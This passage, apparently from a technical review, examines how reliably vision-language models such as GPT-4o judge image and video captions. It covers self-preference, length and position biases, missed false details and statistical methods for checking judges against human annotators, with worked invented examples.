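*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements of longer captions with people's. Graduate students cast 6,522 votes on pairs of detailed image captions written by 14 models and by people, and GPT-4o judged the same pairs. A captioner's win rate under GPT-4o differed from its win rate in the human votes by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for METEOR, a word-overlap measure.

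Their results also show why bias of this kind matters more than random error:

| Method | Same verdict as people on a pair | Rank correlation with people's ranking of captioners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image only | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, image and human reference | 62.7% | 0.94 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.71 |

On single pairs, GPT-4o was only 5 points better than METEOR, and two people agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. But GPT-4o ranked the captioners much more accurately. Random mistakes about individual captions cancel out over hundreds of pairs, but a consistent bias towards one captioner does not. GPT-4o was still weak at comparing good captioners, which matters most when choosing between them. For the most closely matched models, it agreed with people on 55.7% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 62%.

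The 4.4 points are an average over all the captioners, so GPT-4o could still strongly favour its own captions. If it had overrated itself by 16 points and misjudged the other 14 captioners by 3.6 points each, the average would be the same.

Some evidence points against a self-preference that large. Cheng and colleagues also built an automatic version of the benchmark, in which GPT-4o compares captions with the help of human references. Its published leaderboard ranks Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4o, and GPT-4o as judge preferred Gemini's captions to its own in direct comparisons. People also slightly preferred Gemini's captions in direct comparisons (55% to 45%, from 92 votes), although GPT-4o had the highest average win rate overall in the human votes. Gemini's captions were longer, at 169 words against 116, which may have helped them with this judge. Even so, a judge with a strong preference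 for its own captions would be unlikely to rank a rival above itself.

The regression, Philautia-Eval and the human votes are compatible if GPT-4o's self-preference is real but fairly small. Its size for captions can't be estimated much more precisely, because the regression concerns text and Philautia-Eval gives no figure in points.

### Familiar wording and self-recognition

Researchers have proposed several causes of self-preference, and more than one may be at work.

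One factor is familiarity. Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges may overrate text they assign a high probability. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) goes further and describes such judges as effectively equating quality with probability.

The style experiment in *Beyond the Surface* fits this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two Llama models in the same "attractive" style, so neither model was judging its own wording. The smaller model's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 and the larger model's from 3.3 to 1.4. Some bias remained, so wording can't be the whole explanation, although the remaining bias may include the coin-tossing effect described above. Testing GPT-4o directly is difficult because OpenAI's API returns probabilities for the words GPT-4o writes, not for the words in a caption it reads.

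A judge may also recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one of its own summaries beside one by a person, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, it identified its own 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and training on only 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

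That is suggestive, but the training may simply have taught the models to choose their own summary from a pair, and they may have kept doing so when asked which summary was better. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and those models followed the same trend. This makes it less likely that training in general was responsible, but it doesn't rule out such a habit.

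In a second experiment, which needed no training, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2. So telling a judge who wrote a text can sometimes influence its choice. A captioning study can prevent this particular effect by leaving out the names.

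It is less clear that judges recognise their own writing when the names are missing. When GPT-4 saw a single summary instead of a pair, it nearly always denied having written it, even when it had. Panickssery and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 correctly identified which of two fables was its own less than half the time. In the preference-leakage experiments, judges favoured models trained on their output even though they couldn't identify them. Self-recognition may strengthen self-preference, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for it.

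### Related models and shared mistakes

If familiar wording is part of the cause, judges should also favour models that learned from similar data. Koyama and colleagues found signs of this. Four of their 12 models, Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, build on versions of the language model Qwen. With self-preference excluded, these four gave each other above-average marks in 9 of 12 cases. Of the 495 possible groups of four, only one had more such cases. Still, if each case were a coin toss, 9 or more out of 12 would occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own.

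LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions by a version of LLaVA-NeXT. The link between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 is harder to explain because OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data.

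Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that, when judging text, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated outputs from other models in their families as well as their own. The only other GPT model in that study was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the family result for GPT-4o rests on one model. It doesn't show how GPT-4o would score captions from GPT-4o mini or from a video captioner trained on GPT-4o's captions.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations, then had each judge its own answers against the other's. The biases were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the two companies' own instruction-trained versions, which had learned from different data. The researchers present shared training data as a way to reduce self-preference, but the two models probably favoured themselves less because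 their answers had become more alike. If so, self-preference may have turned into family preference, with each model favouring the other's answers over those of a third.

A judge can also overrate a caption because the judge and the captioner make the same mistake. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood in a photograph for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. As a judge, it gave this caption the maximum score, well above its usual 0.76 for its own captions, while most of the other judges scored it below their averages. DeepSeek-VL2 similarly gave 0.94 to its own caption that described a bow as a blowgun. Shared mistakes could explain these scores without any preference for a model's own style, and Gemini might have given the beekeeper caption full marks even if another model had written it.

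A second judge with a different writing style may still misread the same blurred object as the first, or mistake the same camera movement for an event, particularly if the two models trained on overlapping collections of images. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* gives a similar warning about text: a judge from an otherwise unused model family may keep some of the bias because training data overlap.

### What a measurement on video would need

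All of these measurements come from text or still images, and there are reasons to expect a different result for long video captions. A 500-word caption contains far more of the judge's own style than a single sentence does. It also makes more claims about motion and order, on which GPT-4o is weak, so GPT-4o has more mistakes to repeat when it judges. On the other hand, a judge that checks one event at a time has less opportunity to reward style. Scores from one-sentence captions can't show which of these effects is stronger.

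The regression design would work for video with few changes. GPT-4o and several unrelated captioners would describe the same clips. People would rate the captions, and GPT-4o and at least one unrelated judge would score them. The human raters should watch the full clips, because if they saw only the frames sent to GPT-4o, they would miss the same events as GPT-4o.

Two more tests would help separate the causes of the bias. Rewording GPT-4o's captions without changing their content would show how much of the bias depends on style. Inserting GPT-4o's factual mistakes into other models' captions would show whether GPT-4o fails to detect those mistakes regardless of which model wrote the caption.

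The number of clips limits how small a bias such a study can detect. Suppose people and GPT-4o each compare GPT-4o's caption with a rival's for 300 clips, and disagree on a quarter of them. The difference between the win rates they give GPT-4o's captions would then be uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction. A study of this size could reveal a strong self-preference, but measuring one of 2 points with any confidence would take several thousand clips.

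## Judge errors that do not depend on who wrote the caption

Some judges give longer captions higher scores, whoever wrote them. This bias looks like self-preference when GPT-4o's captions are longer than a rival's, and it can hide real self-preference when they are shorter. Other errors can mislead in the same way, but most are easy to test for.

### Longer captions

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to questions about images. GPT-4o's rate of agreement with people was 32.9 percentage points higher when they preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one. If people preferred the longer answer in half of the pairs, a judge with this bias would choose the longer one about 66% of the time.

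Longer captions often contain more information, so some preference for length is reasonable. But in Khedia and colleagues' data, length did not indicate correctness. The median length was 85 words for summaries that annotators accepted and 86 for those they rejected.

Suppose that GPT-4o and a rival each caption the same clips twice, in about 120 words and in about 180, and that people rate all four sets as equally good. GPT-4o then gives them these average scores:

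| Captions by | 120 words | 180 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 79 |
| Rival | 70 | 76 |

At either length, GPT-4o scores its own captions 3 points higher than the rival's, and the extra 60 words add 6 points for both captioners. If nobody controlled the length, and GPT-4o usually wrote 180 words and the rival 120, the scores would be 79 and 70. GPT-4o's self-preference would then appear to be 9 points, but 6 of those would come from length. If the rival wrote the longer captions, GPT-4o would score 73 and the rival 76, and GPT-4o would seem to underrate its own work. Length may have had a similar effect in Cheng and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro's longer captions above its own.

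Asking every captioner for the same length is the cleanest solution. With existing captions, researchers can compare only pairs of similar length, or add word count to Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression. Because the regression already includes human ratings, the new term measures how much more the judge rewards length than people do. Both methods require the captioners' lengths to overlap. If every GPT-4o caption is longer than every rival caption, no calculation can separate the effect of length from self-preference.

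Matching lengths doesn't remove a related bias towards answers that seem more informative. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer, defined as the one with more depth and detail. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the other one. This gap of 59 points fell only to 44.6 in pairs of similar length. GPT-4o's own preferences may have influenced the labels, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap of 40.6 points before length matching. A captioner that fits more specific claims into 150 words could therefore still have an unfair advantage.

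### First or second position

Swapping the order of two captions shows whether a judge favours one position. *TempCloze* (2026) reports a similar test in which video models chose a missing clip from several candidates, shown in four different orders. Depending on the model, the choice changed at least once in 32.4% to 60.7% of cases, although average accuracy hardly changed. Choices were generally less stable when the clips looked alike and differed only in timing.

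The rates may be lower for a caption judge, since it chooses between two texts that can be shown in only two orders. But captions by two good captioners also differ in small ways, so position may matter most in the closest comparisons.

Position bias can look like self-preference only if the judge's own captions appear in one position more often than the other. Randomising the order prevents this, but position bias still makes real differences look smaller. If position decides 40% of randomly ordered comparisons and the judge favours its own captions by 60 to 40 in the rest, the overall result is 56 to 44.

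### Fluent but false detail

A judge can also be too generous to everyone. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025) had several models name the activity in 100 photographs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and people then decided whether the verbs fitted. These are the shares they accepted for two Llama models:

| Predictions | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
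|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, first verb | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, any of five verbs | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, any of five verbs | 40% | 74% | 84% |

Self-preference can't explain these results, because neither judge wrote the predictions. GPT-4o mini was slightly stricter than GPT-4o with the larger Llama model but 10 points more generous with the smaller one, so subtracting a fixed amount from its scores would not correct them. The judges' generosity also made the weaker model look better than it was. On five verbs, the two Llama models were 41 points apart in people's scores, 21 in GPT-4o's and 10 in GPT-4o mini's.

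Yao and colleagues also found that the judgements changed when they reran the same prompt or reworded it. They used a small sample of still images, but a judge that checks a video caption event by event makes the same kind of yes-or-no decision many times.

One possible cause is that the judge makes too little use of the image. Removing the image tests this. In Zou and colleagues' main collection, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. In a second collection, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. Yet when the researchers asked the judges the original questions directly, the judges often answered correctly and still chose the wrong answer when judging.

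Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the scores of 26 judges fell. For each answer, they divided the drop by the largest drop possible on a scale of 1 to 10:

(score with image − score with black image) / (score with image − 1)

A rise in the score counts as zero. The average was 0.049 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and 0.912 for Gemini 3 Pro. At those rates, an answer that scored 9 with the original image would score about 8.6 with a black image if GPT-4.1 mini were the judge, and about 1.7 if Gemini 3 Pro were. A newer model isn't necessarily much better, since GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.192.

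A more direct test is to plant one false detail in a good caption and see whether the score falls. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, made more than 4,000 such edits to answers about images and to generated images. In some settings, the four recent judges they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed more than half of the errors. The judges did better when they compared the original and edited versions side by side than when they scored one version alone. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

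When a judge scored one version at a time, Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the score stayed the same, so a random change in score would count as a detection. Scoring the unedited caption twice shows how often the score changes at random. Scoring a reworded caption with the same meaning shows whether the judge lowers the score for harmless edits.

Judges that watch the video have similar trouble. Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch the clips and list the important errors in each caption. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected caption, its error counts ranked the two correctly only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini because it counted errors in the whole caption, while people judged only the summary.

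### Order, speed and camera movement

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice when a description reverses two events in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*. They used open models, not GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 64% of the time when asked which event came first, and 62% when choosing between two descriptions with opposite orders. When it scored each description separately, it scored the correct one higher only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. It distinguished real events from wrong ones more than 90% of the time in all three formats.

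The model therefore had some information about the order of events that its separate scores hardly reflected. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, giving a single caption an overall score is a poor way to find mistakes in that order, and asking directly which event came first should work better.

Choi and colleagues also tested claims about how long events last and how often they happen. Duration is the closest of these to speed. Correct claims outscored wrong ones 67% of the time on average for duration and 52% for frequency. A version of the model trained to reason before answering reached 84% for duration and 79% for frequency, but it was no better on order.

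Models may also rely on how things usually happen instead of what the video shows. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) gave models false claims about videos, including claims that changed the order of events. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than chance at rejecting them. In a separate test with reordered, blank or unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of the models' errors were answers that described the usual procedure, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. If a cook in a video adds the eggs last, a judge with this habit may accept a caption that says the cook added them earlier, as is usual.

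Choi and colleagues' tests don't cover camera movement, but errors about it can require extensive rewriting. Khedia and colleagues' annotators rewrote nearly all of the text in 21.6% of the corrected segments that had a camera error, compared with 5.5% of those with an omission.

Sending the judge the frames in reverse is a simple test of whether it checks both order and camera movement. A pan to the left becomes a pan to the right and a closing door becomes an opening one, while every object stays in the picture. If an accurate caption that mentions such movements gets the same score either way, the judge isn't using the order of the frames. To test whether the judge checks speed, it is easier to edit the caption, for example by changing "quickly" to "slowly".

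### Events between the frames

A judge can't check an event that none of its frames show. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about brief events. Of the 609 events they timed, 87.7% lasted a second or less. When they removed the frames that showed the events, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7%. More frames helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five.

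More frames don't solve the whole problem. At eight frames per second, people decided that the frames contained enough evidence for at least 278 of 300 questions, but the open models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. These models were answering questions, not judging captions, but a judge has to notice the same events. If a planted-error test records which errors are visible in the frames, it can show whether a judge missed an error because of missing frames or poor judgement.

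In an invented 60-second clip, a man in a green apron cuts a lemon and squeezes it into a bowl. A cat jumps onto the counter and he lifts it down. He whisks the mixture quickly, dropping the whisk once. The camera pans left to a window and back, and he pours the mixture into a jug. The judge receives the first, middle and last frames, as in G-VEval, which Tong and colleagues designed for much shorter clips. The first frame shows the man with a whole lemon, the middle one shows him whisking beside the squeezed halves, and the last shows him pouring.

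Each edit below makes one part of an accurate caption false:

| Edit | When it happens | Can the three frames reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The apron is blue, not green | Whole clip | Yes, in every frame |
| He pours into a frying pan, not a jug | 55–60 s | Yes, in the last frame |
| He pours before he whisks | 25–60 s | Yes, from the order of the last two frames |
| A dog jumps up, not a cat | 18–22 s | No |
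| The cat arrives before he cuts the lemon | 5–22 s | No, both orders fit the frames |
| He drops the whisk twice, not once | 38–41 s | No |
| He whisks slowly, not quickly | 25–45 s | No, though blur might give a hint |
| The camera pans right, not left | 46–54 s | No, it returns before the last frame |

A perfect judge would catch three of the eight errors, or 38%. A judge that caught two would have a detection rate of 25% overall but 67% on the three detectable errors. With one frame per second, every edit except the one about speed becomes detectable. If the judge still misses the dog, the miss can't be explained by too few frames.

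Even with three frames, a judge might give a lower score to a caption that says a dog jumped onto the counter than to one that says a cat did, because cats do this more often. Repeating the comparison without frames would expose this, since a judge that still prefers the cat caption is relying on what is plausible.

Missing frames can also make GPT-4o appear to favor its own captions. Suppose it writes and judges captions using the same three frames of a clip, while another model captions the whole clip. If a cat appears only in the other frames, GPT-4o's caption leaves it out and the other model's correctly includes it. As a judge, GPT-4o may then mark the cat as invented and prefer its own caption, but the same error would favor any captioner that used only those three frames.

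## Checking the judge against people

When researchers plant an error in a caption, they know the right answer, but captioners may make different mistakes from the ones researchers think to plant. To find out how often GPT-4o misjudges real captions, researchers need people to judge some of the same captions. GPT-4o is then scored against those people's labels, so careless labeling can make it look more or less accurate than it is.

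### Collecting the labels

A careful check has seven steps:

1. Choose clips that vary in difficulty, for example in length, number of events and amount of camera movement. Include every captioner's caption of each clip, so that no captioner benefits from easier videos.
2. If the judge checks facts one at a time, break the captions into single claims and draw a few at random from each caption.
3. Remove the captioners' names, shuffle the captions and hide the judge's verdicts.
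4. Show the annotators the whole video, and let them pause and replay it. If they also need a reference caption, show it only after they have recorded a first answer.
5. Have at least two people label each item independently, with "can't tell" as an option. A third person can settle disagreements, but keep the original labels, because nobody can measure agreement between people without them.
6. Measure how well the people agree with one another. If they often disagree, improve the instructions before testing the judge.
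7. Run the judge on the same items and compare its answers with theirs. Leave out any items that helped in writing the judge's prompt.

Sixty clips and five captioners give 300 captions, and taking four claims from each gives 1,200 claims. If two annotators each check every claim, at a minute per claim, they need 40 hours in total. Taking the same number of claims from fewer captions would save viewing time but provide less information, because errors tend to cluster within a caption, as they did in Khedia and colleagues' data.

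The annotators need the video because an error in the reference can lead them and the judge to the same wrong answer. Suppose a man in a clip holds a torch, but the reference says he holds a knife. Annotators who have only the reference will accept a caption that says "knife" and reject one that correctly says "torch", and so will the judge. The judge then agrees with the annotators on both captions even though it is wrong about both. Labels collected this way show whether the judge compares texts as people do, but not whether the caption is true.

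A random sample may contain too few difficult items. A researcher can deliberately include more, but then has to weight the results. Suppose claims about motion make up half of the sample but only 20% of all claims, and the judge agrees with people on 75% of the motion claims and 95% of the rest. Agreement is 85% in the sample, but 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 95% = 91% across all claims.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

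In an invented check, people and GPT-4o each label 200 claims as true or false:

| | People say true | People say false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o says true | 180 | 12 |
| GPT-4o says false | 4 | 4 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people give the same answer, here 184 of 200, or 92%. But a judge that answered "true" every time would also reach 92%, because people call 184 of the claims true.

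Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each answer. GPT-4o labels 96% of claims true and people label 92% true, so by chance both would label 0.96 × 0.92 = 88.3% of claims true and 0.04 × 0.08 = 0.3% false. Chance agreement is therefore 88.6%. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.886)/(1 − 0.886), or about 0.30. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always labels claims true.

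The most useful figure for a captioning study, in the right-hand column, is that GPT-4o passed 12 of the 16 claims that people judged false. Of the 8 claims it rejected, 4 were true. A researcher who used it to clean up captions would remove a quarter of the false claims and an equal number of true ones. The average accuracy scores are still close, at 96% from GPT-4o and 92% from people.

Sixteen false claims are also too few to measure the miss rate well. The whole sample has 200 claims, but only the false ones count toward this rate, so the 95% confidence interval around 12 out of 16 is wide, from about 51% to 90%.

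The share of false claims also affects agreement. If half of the claims were false and GPT-4o still missed 75% of false claims and rejected about 2% of true ones, agreement would drop from 92% to 61%, and kappa from 0.30 to 0.23. Agreement percentages from samples with different shares of false claims are therefore not comparable, and even kappa shifts somewhat.

A kappa of 0.30 is also hard to interpret without first measuring how well people agree with each other. If two annotators reach only 0.35 on the same claims, the claims may be ambiguous, and a better judge could not score much higher. If they reach 0.80, the problem is clearly the judge.

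### Scores on a scale

For scores from 0 to 100, researchers usually report a correlation such as Kendall's tau, which compares how the judge and people order each pair of captions. Judges often give tied scores, and versions of tau differ in how they treat ties. Suppose people rank five captions from best to worst, and GPT-4o scores them 80, 80, 70, 70 and 60 in the same order. Of the ten pairs, GPT-4o orders eight as people do and ties two. Dividing eight by all ten pairs gives a tau of 0.80. Tau-b, which adjusts for ties, divides eight by √(10 × 8) and gives 0.89. Researchers should therefore state which version they used.

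Correlations also don't measure how harsh or lenient the judge is. If GPT-4o gave every caption 20 points more than people did, tau would still be 1. The gap doesn't matter for ranking captions, but it does when a study keeps every caption above a fixed score.

### The alternative annotator test

Kappa and tau do not settle whether a judge is good enough to take a person's place. The alternative annotator test addresses this directly by comparing the judge with each annotator in turn. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items:

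1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare that annotator's label with the other people's labels, then do the same with the judge's label. Whichever is closer to the others wins the item. If they are equally close, both win.
3. Calculate the share of items won by the judge and the share won by the annotator.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε.
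5. Repeat this for every annotator, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin accounts for the fact that the judge is cheaper and faster than a person. Typical values are 0.1 to 0.2, with higher values for experts, whose time costs more.

This test has the same weakness as percentage agreement when errors are rare. Suppose that three annotators gave identical labels to the 200 claims above. GPT-4o ties with each of them on 184 claims and loses on 16. Ties count as wins for both sides, so GPT-4o wins 92% of the items and each annotator wins 100%. With a margin of 0.15, GPT-4o has to do significantly better than 85%. On 200 claims, 92% is enough, so it passes against all three annotators despite missing 12 of the 16 false claims. On the false claims alone, it would win only 25% of the items and fail easily. It makes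 sense to run the test separately on the claims that most annotators call false, provided there are enough of them.

### What published checks found

Published checks differ in what the judge had to do. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dr.V*, had GPT-4o mark captions as right or wrong in a test for invented content. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, used GPT-5.1 to decide which sentences of a human reference a summary covered. For captions of both sound and picture, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, had Qwen3-32B score each part from 0 to 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AVSCap*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro lists of events and had it decide whether each caption mentioned them. (This Xu and this Wang are not the lead authors of *PercepCap*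 and *Tarsier*.)

The last check comes from a neighbouring field. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had listeners choose the better of two captions describing how someone speaks.

| Study | Judge | Items checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 | 98.5%, kappa 0.96 |
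| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 240 | Correlation 0.71 |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 200 | Rank correlation 0.82 for sound, 0.73 for picture |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 94% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Three open models together | 100 pairs | 85.9%, kappa 0.72 |

The only figures for GPT-4o are also the highest. It agreed with people on 197 of 200 captions, or 98.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95.7% to 99.5%. At that level of agreement, kappa can reach the reported 0.96 only if about a quarter of the captions, or roughly 50, were wrong, so the agreement is not just a result of nearly every caption being right. Even if all three disagreements were wrong captions that GPT-4o accepted, it caught about 94% of the wrong captions.

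The task was easy to judge, though. Luo and colleagues gave each captioner several sets of details and asked it to write a caption using the correct set. In one example, the sets had a person driving, showing, cleaning or closing a red car. The judge mostly had to identify which set the captioner chose, and the researchers note that this makes automatic scoring simpler. A free description of several hundred words has no such list of options, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4o would judge 98.5% of the claims in such a description correctly.

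GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.71 is Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Three annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78, and Xu and colleagues consider the judge comparable to the lower end of that range. But they compared the judge with the average of three people, and each person with only one other. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it should be easier to match.

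The size of this advantage is easy to estimate. The three correlations between people average 0.756. If all annotators spread their scores equally widely, a fourth person as consistent as the others would have an expected correlation with their average of

0.756 / √((1 + 2 × 0.756)/3) = 0.83

GPT-5.1 reached 0.71. By the same calculation, its correlation with single annotators averaged about 0.65, compared with 0.76 between people. It was a useful judge but noticeably worse than another annotator would have been.

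Some of the gap may come from borderline cases. Under its prompt, the judge must reject a reference sentence if the summary covers only part of it and leaves out something important. In one case, a summary described workers near a concrete or plaster machine, and GPT-5.1 did not count this as covering men making plaster. People could reasonably disagree about that. Such strictness does limited harm to the study, which compares summaries of the same videos placed at different points in the input, so an error that affects every position equally cancels out.

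The two graduate students who checked Qwen3-32B's judgements never saw the videos. They read the same reference captions as the judge, and GPT-4.1 had written the visual captions, which people corrected where necessary. The rank correlation of 0.73 therefore shows that the students and the judge compared the texts in similar ways. If GPT-4.1 had misdescribed a scene and nobody noticed, both the students and the judge would have penalised a correct caption. Selvakumar and colleagues also don't report how well the two students agreed, so it is unclear how close 0.73 is to the best possible result.

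The higher figure for sound may partly reflect the choice of clips. In half of them, the researchers had replaced the soundtrack with one that did not fit the picture. One captioner, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 60% for its descriptions of the original soundtracks and 23% for the replacements. A mix of good and bad captions is easier to rank than a set of captions similar in quality. A judge could achieve a fair correlation by telling the two halves apart, even if it ranked the captions within each half badly.

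The 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also raw agreement. It has the reverse of the problem with the 92% in the invented example, because weak captioners mention very few of the listed events. Agreement was 91% on the benchmark's "synergy" events, which require a caption to connect a sound with what is happening on screen. MiniCPM-o, one of the captioners, mentioned fewer than 4% of these events, so a judge that always answered "not mentioned" would agree with people about 96% of the time on its captions. The same judge would agree only 42% of the time on captions from AVSCap-7B, the paper's own captioner, which mentioned 58%. Whether 91% is impressive therefore depends on which captions were in the sample.

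Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem of a shared reference. Thirteen listeners heard only the recordings, while the judges read data about the recordings, such as the speaker's accent, pitch and speed. With two captions to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so 85.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.72. That is much stronger evidence than the invented example's 92% agreement, which had a kappa of 0.30.

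The listeners' agreement with the judges also varied with difficulty. They agreed on 93.3% of the pairs with the widest gap between the judges' scores, but on only 73.3% of near-ties. If 80% of the pairs in a sample had wide gaps and the rest were near-ties, overall agreement would be about 89%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 77%. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons were close, and the close ones matter most when comparing two good captioners.

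### Agreement on single captions and on rankings

A judge can be unreliable on single captions and still rank captioners well, as GPT-4o did in Cheng and colleagues' study. Agreement with people on single captions matters when a study uses the judge to filter a training set or to reward a captioner for individual captions, while agreement on the ranking matters for a leaderboard.

When rankings are compared, each captioner counts as one data point, so the sample is usually small no matter how many captions people read. Chandra and colleagues turned the listeners' choices into a ranking of 14 systems, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.895 with the judges' ranking. Two of the 14 were sets of reference captions, which the judges scored above 9 out of 10, while the best model scored 7.35. If the listeners also ranked those two sets first, in the same order as the judges, the correlation across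 the 12 models alone was about 0.83, which is still high and is the relevant figure for comparing models.

A few systems can also lower a correlation. Chai and colleagues published both VDCscore, which uses questions about the reference caption, and human Elo ratings for 16 captioners. Spearman's correlation for these can be calculated from d, the difference between a captioner's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

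With n = 16, the squared differences add up to about 280, and ρ is about 0.59. Four of the captioners are versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, which were designed for still images. Removing them and re-ranking the other 12 from 1 to 12 lowers the sum to just over 20 and raises ρ to about 0.92. Most of the disagreement between VDCscore and people is therefore over these four models.

The 0.92 correlation for 12 systems should not replace the 0.59 for all 16, because leaving out the worst-fitting systems will raise almost any correlation, and a new captioner might be another exception. With only 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 is also wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.85. But the four exceptions are closely related models, which is unlikely to be the result of random error. VDCscore seems to judge something about their captions differently than people do. Its ranking of the other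 12 is more trustworthy than where it places any of these four.

Wang and colleagues also tested rankings by taking three captioners with similar scores and having Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B score their captions of 200 videos. All three judges put the captioners in the same order, although Gemini's overall scores ranged only from 14.15% to 15.02%. Because the captioners were so close, this was a demanding test of whether judges agree. But all three judges read the same captions and the same lists of events, so any luck in the choice of videos affected them equally, and they could agree on an order that another 200 videos would reverse.

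The three captioners in this test were also among the weakest on the benchmark. The top scores were 60.97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 60.54% for Gemini 3 Flash and 60.44% for AVSCap-7B. Another Gemini model judged the captions, and AVSCap-7B was trained on captions by Gemini 3 Flash. A bias toward Gemini-style captions could easily have a larger effect than the half-point differences among the top scores, and the test can't detect it because its three captioners are unrelated to Gemini.

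### Error rates for each captioner

Overall agreement can hide self-preference because it counts every mistake the same way, whether it helps or hurts a captioner. In this invented example, GPT-4o judges 250 claims from its own captions and 250 from a rival's. People judge 200 of each to be true and 50 to be false.

| | GPT-4o's captions | Rival's captions |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the judge passes | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
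| True claims the judge rejects | 0 of 200 (0%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to people | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 90% | 74% |

The two captioners are equally accurate, but the GPT-4o judge gives its own captions a 16-point lead. Its overall agreement with people is 90% and kappa is about 0.68, which many researchers would accept. Agreement is also 90% for each captioner, so reporting it separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Reporting the rates of wrong passes and wrong rejections for each captioner would reveal it, because the judge wrongly passes mostly GPT-4o's captions and wrongly rejects mostly the rival's.

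The judge's errors change a captioner's score by the number of false claims passed minus the number of true claims rejected, divided by the total number of claims. For GPT-4o, this is (25 − 0)/250, so its score is 10 points too high. For the rival, it is (5 − 20)/250, so its score is 6 points too low. With enough labels, a researcher can use these error rates to correct the scores as well as detect the bias.

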